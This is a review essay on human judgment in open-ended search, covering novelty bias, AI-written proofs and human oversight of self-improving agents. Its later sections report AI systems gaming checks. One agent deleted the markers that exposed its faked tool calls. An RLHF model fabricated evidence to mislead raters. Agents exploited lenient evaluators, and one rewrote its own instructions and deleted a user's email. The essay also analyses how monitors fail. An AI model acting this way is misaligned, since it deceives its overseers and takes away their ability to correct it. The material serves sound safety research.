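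The journals accepted manuscripts in the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than those in the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%. Conventionality had a larger effect, at 19.9 points. Reviewers' recommendations depended little on novelty, so most of the preference for novelty came from editors. At *Cell*, editors favored the most novel fifth by 18.1 points even among manuscripts that reviewers had liked equally. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others.

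The main weakness is missing data. The team measured novelty from published versions, so they left out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't match to a later publication. For *Cell*, that was about half of the rejected manuscripts. If very novel rejected manuscripts were the least likely to be published, the study overestimates the journals' preference for novelty. The team still found a preference for novelty in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions, where they could measure it from the original manuscripts.

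Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain how both findings could be true. A surprising idea is one that reviewers think unlikely to be true. Results in a finished paper can change their minds, but a grant applicant has no results yet. Unbiased reviewers could therefore reject surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers.

Choosing stepping stones resembles reviewing grants, because raters have to predict what a choice will lead to. A rater can see whether a picture is attractive, but its value as a stepping stone depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The same person might welcome a new picture when selecting for attractiveness but reject it when asked whether it will lead anywhere.

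### Mixed reviews as a warning sign

The strongest evidence that people disagree more about novel ideas comes from five studies by Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot (2024), described in the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*. In 523 audience evaluations of films shown at the Sundance festival, opinions varied more about the more novel films. The researchers also had participants rate the novelty of 1,088 business ideas pitched on the television show *Shark Tank*. Other participants then judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel ideas, and again disagreed more about the novel ones.

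Johnson and Proudfoot also found that people read disagreement as a bad sign and withdraw their support, so a new idea can lose support even if its average rating is no lower than a familiar idea's. In an interview with Nautilus, Johnson explained that people compare a new thing with different reference points, and recommended giving all evaluators the same criteria. Shared criteria make sense for a company that must choose one product, but in an open-ended search they could remove the enthusiasts an unusual artifact depends on.

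These findings conflict with the two studies of scientific review, neither of which found more disagreement about novel work. This may be because Johnson and Proudfoot asked people how novel the business ideas seemed, while the other teams counted unusual combinations of keywords or journals. Scientists in one field also share training and standards that film audiences and the public may lack.

### Ideas written by AI

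Experts can also err in favor of novelty. *The Novelty Problem*, a blog post, reports that 79 expert reviewers rated research ideas written by language models as more novel than ideas from their own colleagues. When researchers then carried the ideas out, the ratings of the AI ideas fell sharply:

| Change in rating once carried out | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.049 | 0.010 |
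| Excitement | −1.760 | 0.078 |
| Effectiveness | −1.879 | 0.052 |

The changes for the human ideas were close to zero, and on many measures these ideas ended up ahead. The post concludes that novelty ratings at the idea stage measured unfamiliarity. These reviewers could not tell which new ideas were good, though they did not dislike novelty, so a search that rewarded their first impressions would have kept the wrong ideas.

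Ratings also change over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) cites research showing that an annotator can score the same text differently when asked twice, that annotators are less consistent on harder tasks, and that exposure to AI-made material changes people's standards. Scores collected early in a long search may therefore not be comparable with later ones.

### Whether boredom reverses the bias

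Machado (2017), in *Survival of the Beautiful*, makes the opposite complaint about evolutionary art. He writes that users who choose every parent by hand see only a small part of the search space and end up "valuing novelty over quality", which harms the results. He mentions this together with user fatigue and gives no data.

Some earlier results fit his remark. For example, Hall and Yaman's participants gave high ratings to newly inserted random images, and novel images on Artbreeder received extra likes.

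The grant reviewers probably judged novelty against a whole field, while Machado's users judged it against the last few screens. After seeing forty foxes, a user may welcome an owl, even though owls are familiar. Boredom could therefore make people want a change without making them more willing to choose something strange.

A user's constant desire for something different could shorten the lines of descent that lead to discoveries, because the user may abandon a promising line after a few steps. One could test this by showing the same strange artifact early in some sessions and late in others, then comparing how often people select it and how long they continue from it.

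### How a small bias adds up

A discovery usually depends on a series of selections. If a person keeps a line of search going with probability $p$ at each step, and dropping it once ends it, it survives $k$ steps with probability $p^k$.

| Selections needed | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.75$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 24% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.0001% |

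A bias that lowers the chance of choosing the needed option at each step from 0.8 to 0.5 makes a five-step discovery about ten times less likely. Even a drop from 0.8 to 0.75, which might be easy to miss in a study of single choices, makes a twenty-step discovery almost four times less likely.

The calculation treats each selection as independent, which suits a paid crowd where a different person judges each step. One person with steady tastes would do better if those tastes favored the line, and worse if they didn't.

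The calculation also assumes that a line gets only one chance at each step. If an archive keeps every artifact and shows each artifact to three people, a 0.5 chance per person becomes a chance of $1 - 0.5^3$, or 0.875, at each step. The chance of completing five steps then rises from 3% to 51%.

Suppose now that the artifact is so strange that each visitor has only a 3% chance of continuing from it. If 100 visitors see it, the chance that at least one does so is

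$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

Selecting by average score would discard an artifact that only a few visitors rate highly. If three visitors give it 10 out of 10 and the other 97 give it 4, it averages 4.18 and ranks below any artifact that everyone rates 6.

If each step of a five-step line needs this kind of luck, the line survives about 78% of the time when 100 visitors see each step, but only about 2% of the time when 20 do. A site that keeps unpopular artifacts but rarely shows them therefore loses most of the benefit of keeping them.

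### Which designs tolerate the bias

Branching lets a line continue even if most people dislike it, because one person who likes it is enough. It also puts less pressure on the person choosing, who doesn't decide for anyone else. *Do you see what I see?* reports that being a decision-maker makes people more cautious, so branching may make them less cautious, though nobody has tested this on a site like Picbreeder.

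A scoring rule can give a shared population part of the same protection. Lehman and Miikkulainen's rule counts top ratings, so three enthusiasts would count for more than 97 lukewarm viewers. Letting raters keep several artifacts may also help. Mueller and colleagues warn that asking for the single best idea can itself provoke the bias, and a pairwise preference asks for nearly the same thing.

Quality diversity cancels part of the bias by comparing artifacts only within a cell. Two artifacts in the same cell are usually about equally novel, so raters mark both down by about the same $b_i$, and the difference between their scores still reflects their quality. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from occupied cells, so a low score doesn't make the artifact in an unusual cell less likely to be picked. Novel artifacts lose this protection if the algorithm also requires a minimum score, or if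 the grid's dimensions don't capture what is new about them, so that they compete with familiar artifacts.

A fixed preference model that always keeps the higher-scoring artifact is especially bad for novelty. If 100 visitors each have a 3% chance of choosing an unusual artifact, at least one of them will probably choose it, but the model will reject it every time. A program could avoid this by treating the model's prediction as a probability and occasionally keeping the lower-scoring artifact.

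All these remedies help only if some people like the artifact, so it matters whether novelty divides people. Suppose the 3% is an average over many strange artifacts, of which half appeal to 6% of visitors and half to nobody. The chance that at least one of 100 visitors continues a given artifact then falls from 95% to about 50%, and keeping it on the site longer barely raises that chance. If Johnson and Proudfoot are right that novelty divides people, most strange artifacts will appeal to someone. If novelty instead lowers scores without widening their spread, as it did among the grant evaluators, fewer of them will, and the search needs some way to continue from artifacts that nobody chose, such as picking a few parents at random.

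## Artifacts that raters cannot judge

Raters sometimes cannot judge an artifact at all, which is different from understanding it and disliking it. Adding more raters doesn't help, because they make the same errors. They may see only part of the artifact, such as a short clip from one camera, or see all of it but lack the knowledge or time to check it. The artifact may also depend on concepts that nobody has yet, so no expert could explain why it is good.

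### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to choose. The method fitted a preference model to the choices, trained the agent to score well on it, and sent clips of the agent's new behavior back to the raters. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

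OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained with human feedback that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

Two features of the method might have caught this but could not. Raters could mark a pair of clips as impossible to compare, and the program then ignored that pair, but a rater who is fooled has no reason to do so. The preference model also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. If the scores alone give a clip a probability $\hat P$ of winning, the model expects

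$$P = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

Even a far better clip has at most a 95% chance of winning, so one stray click does little damage. This allowance for random mistakes doesn't help when a camera angle misleads all raters in the same way. The white lines worked because somebody had noticed the trick and knew which information was missing.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

Showing raters the whole artifact doesn't help if they can't check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a language model on the approval of such raters. The two tasks were to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and to write a program.

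For the questions, they trained the model on the scores of a preference model, either a general one or one fitted to judgments of this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 computing students ten minutes to judge each program. The raters did not know which version of the model they were judging, and earned more for correct judgments.

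| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific preference model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

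Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

After training, the model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself within an argument. Its programs became harder to read, so raters fell back on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. Its incorrect programs could pass all of those tests while passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model.

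In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge the claim that ordinary training caused this. They examined the experiment's code and report that the training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The preference model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

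They then repeated the training with the general preference model. This time they gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the preference score rose. Their replication covers one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a limit on answer length may have favored dense, unreadable programs.

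The human results still show that people approve many wrong answers when they are short of time, but the critique changes the explanation of where those answers came from. It suggests that training rewards correctness when the judge can tell right from wrong, and persuasion when it cannot. Wen and colleagues' control supports this explanation, because a model trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled raters far less often. Chatbot developers can fix such a setup by giving the judge the missing text, but in an open-ended search the judge may lack information that nobody can supply.

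*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some evidence from a different setup. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose above 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Moves that experts did not expect

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) recounts that its 37th move in one of the games completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of something only a machine knew. A search that selected Go moves by expert approval might well have discarded this one. AlphaGo did not depend on expert approval because the rules of Go determine who has won.

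Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people can learn such knowledge afterward. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts, units of knowledge that motivate a plan of several moves, and represented each as a list of numbers with as few nonzero entries as possible. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games, and only if another AI program without the concept could learn and use it.

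Next they turned the concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fight is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Four of the world's best grandmasters solved such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then solved more. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

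This shows that experts can learn at least some concepts that are new to them, but not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already removed any concepts that another program failed to learn. There were also only four participants, all about as close to the frontier of chess as anyone can be. And they learned from puzzles for which a teacher could tell them the right move. Nobody could set such puzzles for an unfamiliar kind of music, because the only standard is the raters' own reaction.

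### How a misjudgment spreads through a search

When someone misjudges a finished product, the damage is one bad product. In a search the misjudged artifact becomes a parent. Suppose that one new artifact in five contains a hidden flaw that all its descendants inherit. Raters approve every sound artifact and a share $f$ of the flawed ones, and only approved artifacts reproduce. The chance that a line of $k$ approved artifacts is still sound is

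$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2f}\right)^{k}$$

| Flawed artifacts that raters approve | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 30% | 93% | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 48% | 89% | 57% | 32% | 10% |

The lower two rows use approximately the rates that Wen and colleagues measured for programs before and after training. After one step, the rows differ by four points, which a spot check would probably miss. After twenty steps, the line is more than twice as likely to be sound with the better raters.

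Later raters can't easily find the flaw because they see only the descendants. If all fifteen artifacts on the screen inherited it, choosing among them can't expose it. The loop that Christiano and colleagues built has the same weakness. Once the preference model favors clips in which the hand hides the object, the agent produces more of them, and raters increasingly compare one fake grasp with another. Real but clumsy grasps, which would have exposed the trick, stop appearing.

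The table is too pessimistic in some respects. A flaw may become visible later, and if someone traces it to its origin, an archive lets the search return to an ancestor that predates the mistake. Mistakes also matter less where descendants don't depend on their ancestors being right. For example, a picture that a rater kept for a bad reason can still be a stepping stone, whereas a program that calls a faulty function is faulty too.

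### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics depends on earlier results more than any other field, since one false lemma undermines everything built on it. Its checking has also moved furthest from human raters. In November 2026, about four hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

The conjecture compares two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Larger tables have many more products to add up, but the only difference is still that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. A computer can find the determinant of an $n \times n$ table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially, like $n^3$ or $n^4$. The conjecture says that this is impossible for the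 permanent. Anthropic's proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that the permanent needs at least

$$2^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)}$$

operations, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. Any polynomial $n^c$ equals $2^{c \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds $c \log n$ whatever $c$ is, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has the slightly weaker exponent 5/4.

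Both proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that no mathematician had worked through the whole argument by hand at the time of the release. This did not delay the verdict. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that Lean certifies such proofs to a standard well beyond what journals normally demand. In the terms of the table, a search that keeps only proofs Lean has accepted has an $f$ of zero, so its twentieth theorem is as sound as its first.

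People still have to check what Lean has proved. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the program verifies a different theorem. Checking the translation is a much smaller job than checking the proof, because it involves only the statement and the definitions it uses. But a misjudgment here could still spread, since every later theorem that uses a wrong definition inherits the mistake.

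Some results are also hard to put into Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can carry out a few simple operations in polynomial time. Fortnow had left this step out of his write-up because it was so obvious, but proving it formally is very complicated. The obstacle may not last. Fortnow began the post to explain why a major result about memory-limited computation had no Lean proof, and OpenAI released one before he published the post.

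Few other artifacts can be checked this completely. Games have winners and programs have tests, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of, as the students who judged Wen and colleagues' programs found. Pictures and stories have no comparable check.

### What is left for people to judge

People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems at once in October 2026, only some of them with Lean versions. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her calling a central construction in the proof "alien craziness". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof of a problem he had left open in 2016 is correct, since it reportedly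 has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it.

The gap between checking a proof and understanding it existed before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student in 1985. When he began to present it, his advisor asked for the intuition instead, and he had none.

Whether a result matters is a separate question. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025) suggested that once machines check proofs, referees could focus on whether a theorem deserves publication. Specialists agree that VP ≠ VNP is important, and Fortnow called it the most important result in his field so far that year. They are less sure what it will lead to. 张 reports that a Cambridge researcher thinks the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, but that how widely they apply needs further study.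 Fortnow thinks they provide no method for the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

A search would need to turn such judgments into something it can use. AI judges are not yet an obvious substitute, because most of them did poorly at picking the more promising research proposal. One possible measure is how far a result changes what experts believe about other questions. Aaronson, for example, had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP. He dropped to 95% when AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and went back up to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. His odds went from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1 and then up to 24 to 1, so on a logarithmic scale the refutation moved him about twice as far as the proof. The measure is easy to collect, but it depends on the expert's calibration, and it misses results that open up questions nobody had asked.

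Another is later use. Lean files record which theorems each proof relies on, so a program could count how many later theorems depend on a given one, much as Picbreeder's ancestry records show which pictures became stepping stones. But the count takes time to build up, as citations to novel papers do. It is also easy to inflate when the same AI system writes the later theorems, unless the count includes only problems that people had posed beforehand.

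The chess study suggests a way to measure understanding directly, by giving experts related problems before and after they study a result. University departments may soon collect similar evidence when hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a statement by a group of theory faculty on hiring in the age of AI. The statement recommends considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and testing much more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. If experts can't use a result even after serious study, their opinion of its importance should count for little in deciding what the search builds on next.

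## Human oversight as a safeguard for AI-generating algorithms

The artifacts of an open-ended search can themselves be AI systems. Clune (2019) proposed this in *AI-GAs* as a route to general AI, meaning AI that roughly matches or exceeds human abilities. He argues that most researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and that somebody will later have to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start from a few simple ingredients and learn the design of the neural networks, the way they learn, and the environments they learn in. Clune cites Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm that produced the human mind, as evidence that this can work. He describes one version that aims at a set task and stops when it succeeds, and an open-ended version that keeps inventing new environments.

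Clune considers AI-generating algorithms more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. By definition, they try to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence greater than ours, and the scientist who first finds the right ingredients may only realize it afterwards. Designers would also have less control over the resulting AI's values. If they copied the competition found in nature, the AI might be violent or deceptive because those traits helped it win. Some might use competition anyway if they thought it was faster. The result would probably be a large black box, although Clune grants that hand-built networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter. He published the idea partly because he expects society to pursue it if it is the fastest route, and thinks people should know the risks beforehand.

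### What people are supposed to do

Ecoffet and colleagues trace the difficulty to the designer's indirect control over an open-ended search. The designer writes incentives that seem likely to lead to a goal, but the resulting agents have desires of their own. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use birth control to avoid reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues see this gap as a potential benefit as well as a danger, because they think that justice, creativity and much else of moral worth came from people moving beyond what evolution rewarded.

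Human input might make open-ended search safer. People could select artifacts, change the incentives while the search runs, stop an agent before it causes harm, and continue breeding from what the search has produced. This takes a lot of human time, so one suggestion is to test whether models trained on human preferences could guide the search. These ideas come from a research agenda that makes few confident recommendations.

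OMNI likewise proposes to keep using human feedback to correct its model of which tasks are interesting. This would help keep the search away from trivial tasks, but it does not check whether an interesting task is dangerous.

Hughes and colleagues argue that people can give informed guidance only if they at least partly understand what the search has found. They therefore favor systems that explain their discoveries or even aim to teach people. They also want the system to alert people to unexpected and possibly important artifacts, because a search without a stated objective has no obvious setting to adjust. A search is no longer open-ended for people who can't follow it, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness both require people to understand the search.

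That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a search can keep running after it stops being open-ended for people. People may also get better at predicting the features they have chosen to follow in the artifacts without learning anything about how dangerous the artifacts are.

Sheth and colleagues propose layered oversight. People would monitor artifacts, filter which ones go on to the next round, and intervene when something looks unsafe. Since people can't check everything, lightweight automatic monitors would screen all the output and pass worrying cases to more capable supervisors. Specialized AI overseers would also evolve alongside the search to keep up with new kinds of artifacts. Sheth and colleagues offer these as research directions, not complete solutions.

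### Preferring an artifact and clearing it as safe

Several of these proposals rely on preferences, which reveal little about risk. People may love the design of a robot that would injure someone, and a rater who compares two artifacts picks one even if both are dangerous. Training a preference model on such answers doesn't solve this. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between scores matter, so the model doesn't provide the threshold for acceptability that a veto needs.

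Human feedback can also steer a search despite errors that would make a veto unreliable. A 55–45 preference against a style can nearly eliminate it within 20 generations, but a reviewer who catches 55% of dangerous artifacts lets the other 45% through. Even a reviewer who catches 99% has only a 37% chance of stopping every one of 100 dangerous artifacts.

Averaging makes preferences more reliable but can hide a warning. If three reviewers out of 100 notice a danger, the average barely changes, so a safety rule might let any single reviewer block an artifact. But if each of the 100 independently objects to 1% of harmless artifacts, together they would block 63% of the harmless ones. Strange artifacts would probably be blocked most often, and some of those are the stepping stones that the search needs.

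Stepping stones cause a further problem, because a harmless artifact can have harmful descendants even if every reviewer judged it correctly. Someone trying to keep cars off Picbreeder would have had no reason to reject Stanley's alien. Sheth and colleagues state the problem formally. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that artifact $A$ would do, and $M_t$ what an observer knows at time $t$. The risk that the observer estimates is

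$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

A safety check made at time $t$ fails to cover the rest of the search if one artifact falls below the acceptable risk $\epsilon$ and a later one does not:

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

Both risks in this formula are the observer's own estimates, so the formula misses the worse failure, in which the observer can't recognize the danger in the later artifact and therefore estimates its risk as low.

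Ecoffet and colleagues would like a search to find desirable artifacts without ever trying out catastrophic ones. They call this selective discovery. One benchmark they propose builds on the innovation engine, which has one cell per image category. The program would have to fill the cells for a list of wanted categories without ever finding a high-scoring image for any forbidden category. To do this reliably, it would need some ability to predict which categories a parent image's offspring will fall into.

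### What people review in self-improving agents

Clune is also one of the developers of a system that automates a small part of AI research. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, coding agents rewrite their own code. Each agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. The search changes only that software:

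1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

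Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The archive mattered because the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but a later agent descended from them beat all its predecessors.

The program could test changes and use them to produce new agents without requiring human approval. Zhang and colleagues monitored scores and code changes, ran the agents in isolated containers with time limits, and kept a record of each agent's full ancestry for later review. They found no harmful behavior in the main experiments.

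Zhang and colleagues found cheating in a side experiment that rewarded agents for no longer making up the output of tools they had never run. The program added special markers to the log each time a tool was really used, so the same markers in the language model's own text meant it was faking a tool call. One agent, after only two changes in its line of descent, got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It was still faking tool calls, but the program could no longer detect them. The agents couldn't see the checking code in this experiment, and the researchers report that cheating was more frequent when agents could see it.

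Later systems involve people to very different degrees. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure that generates improvements. They published logs of every prompt, code change and result. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own software. The system holds back any edit with a suspiciously large gain until somebody reviews it. Outside its autonomous mode, a person must also approve any new evaluator (a program that scores the agent's work) before it takes effect. *AskALCF* (2026) describes an assistant for users of a supercomputing center. Experts correct its mistakes and explain why, the system turns their explanations into proposed changes, and human reviewers decide on every change that would reach users.

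| System | What people review | When |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores, code changes and ancestry | During and after the run |
| Hyperagents | Logs of prompts, code changes and results | During and after the run |
| Infinity Machine | Unusually large gains and new evaluators | Before they take effect |
| AskALCF | Every change that would reach users | Before release |

Other systems rely mainly on containment or on AI reviewers. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports using isolated containers without network access, but reports no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. The coding agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) uses language models to review changes to its own core.

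### Seeing an artifact in time

For human oversight to prevent harm, four things have to be true:

- People see an artifact before it acts or reproduces.
- They can recognize harm.
- Their decision changes what comes next.
- They keep pace with the search.

A failure of any one of these is enough to let a harmful artifact through.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new agent ran code during its tests, and could become a parent, before anyone had examined it. One could argue that review could wait until somebody wanted to use the agent elsewhere, because it acted only inside a sealed container. That is a good argument for agents that solve closed programming tasks, but not for agents that are useful only because they have access to someone's accounts.

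Sheth and colleagues describe such a case involving OpenClaw, software for running autonomous AI agents. An agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior. People noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later.

*Infinity Machine* holds back large gains, which is a partial remedy. This might have caught the agent that reached a perfect score by removing the markers. But the rule applies only to large improvements, so an agent that became slightly better and slightly more dangerous with every change would pass.

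### Recognizing harm

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies covering algorithms such as those that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most research contradicts the assumption behind all of them, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Green cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

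These studies concern decisions about individuals and were done before reviewers could ask a capable language model for help. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is newer and closer to self-improving agents. Its raters approved nearly half of the wrong programs from a trained model, but they had little time, and more time might have helped.

Zhang and colleagues caught the agent that removed the markers, but under favorable conditions. They had written the scoring function, knew what a real solution would involve, and could read the change in the code. A reviewer facing an unfamiliar architecture would have none of these advantages. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that understanding even moderately complex new architectures would take an inordinate amount of work with the methods of 2020, and they call for automatic ways to interpret such architectures.

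Supporters of oversight answer that AI systems can explain artifacts to people or review them first. Four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's chess moves, which shows that experts can sometimes come to understand what an AI system does. AI review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer resembles the agent under review, and *Ouroboros* lists shared blind spots among its limitations. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same changes.

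### Making a decision last

A veto does little if the search can work around it, for example by refilling an emptied grid cell with a near copy. In self-improving agents, a veto may also come too late. *Mendel Gödel Machine* warns that a bad self-edit can persist in later descendants, so reviewers who find one have to trace everything that inherited it. The recorded ancestry in the Darwin Gödel Machine makes this possible, and *Infinity Machine* can roll back any generation.

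Reviewers could also act on whole branches. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of performance across an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Reviewers could apply the same idea to risk and close a branch after several of its members turned out to be harmful, though they would still have to wait for the harm to appear.

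People lose control more completely if agents can change the rules of the search. In its main experiments, *Hyperagents* kept the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents fixed, partly for safety. In a further experiment, the latest agent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Every run started with random choice, and the agents soon invented rules that balanced high scores against neglected agents. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So far, developers give up little performance by keeping this part of the system out of the agents' reach. That may change as agents improve, which would make handing over control more tempting.

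Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. *Infinity Machine* partly does this with a core program that grades all work separately and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the program's own files. OpenClaw shows what can happen without such a barrier. Sheth and colleagues report that one agent lost its instructions to ask before acting when the software compressed its working memory. It began deleting its user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely.

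Ecoffet and colleagues cite biological examples of both successful and failed control. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused serious ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders kept choosing which foxes reproduced, whereas the bees and toads bred on their own once loose. This fits the view that oversight depends on keeping control of reproduction.

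### Keeping pace

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran slowly enough for closer human review. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents, or about six a day. At half an hour per code change, one person could have checked every agent before it reproduced, with 40 hours of work in total.

Human review is harder in a search through a million candidates, since even a glance at each would take months. *Hyperagents* warns that self-improving systems could come to evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". Sheth and colleagues argue that a search can't maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, so its designers should be open about which they prioritize. They would accept weaker safety guarantees for art and games, and slower exploration for drug discovery. They also suggest limiting how much complexity can increase from one artifact to the next, so that reviewers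 can still understand the results.

Layered monitors would reduce the work of human review but make it less reliable. Suppose that 100 of a million artifacts are dangerous, and that an automatic monitor flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the others. People then have to review about 10,100 artifacts, which takes about 840 hours at five minutes each. Only about one in 106 of these is dangerous, and long runs of false alarms are likely to make reviewers careless. The monitor also misses five dangerous artifacts, so no one reviews them.

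People could save more time by reviewing evaluators instead of artifacts, because one approved evaluator can score any number of artifacts. This is why the rule in *Infinity Machine* that a person must approve new evaluators is useful. However, a flaw in one evaluator can affect every artifact it scores. Agents in that system exploited lenient evaluators four times, and openly said so in two of those cases. An evaluator that was sound when approved may become unreliable once agents learn to exploit it, so people would need to check it again as the search continues.

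### Deciding before the search starts

Green proposes institutional oversight of government algorithms rather than letting them decide alone. This oversight begins before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public reviewed and approved the justification.

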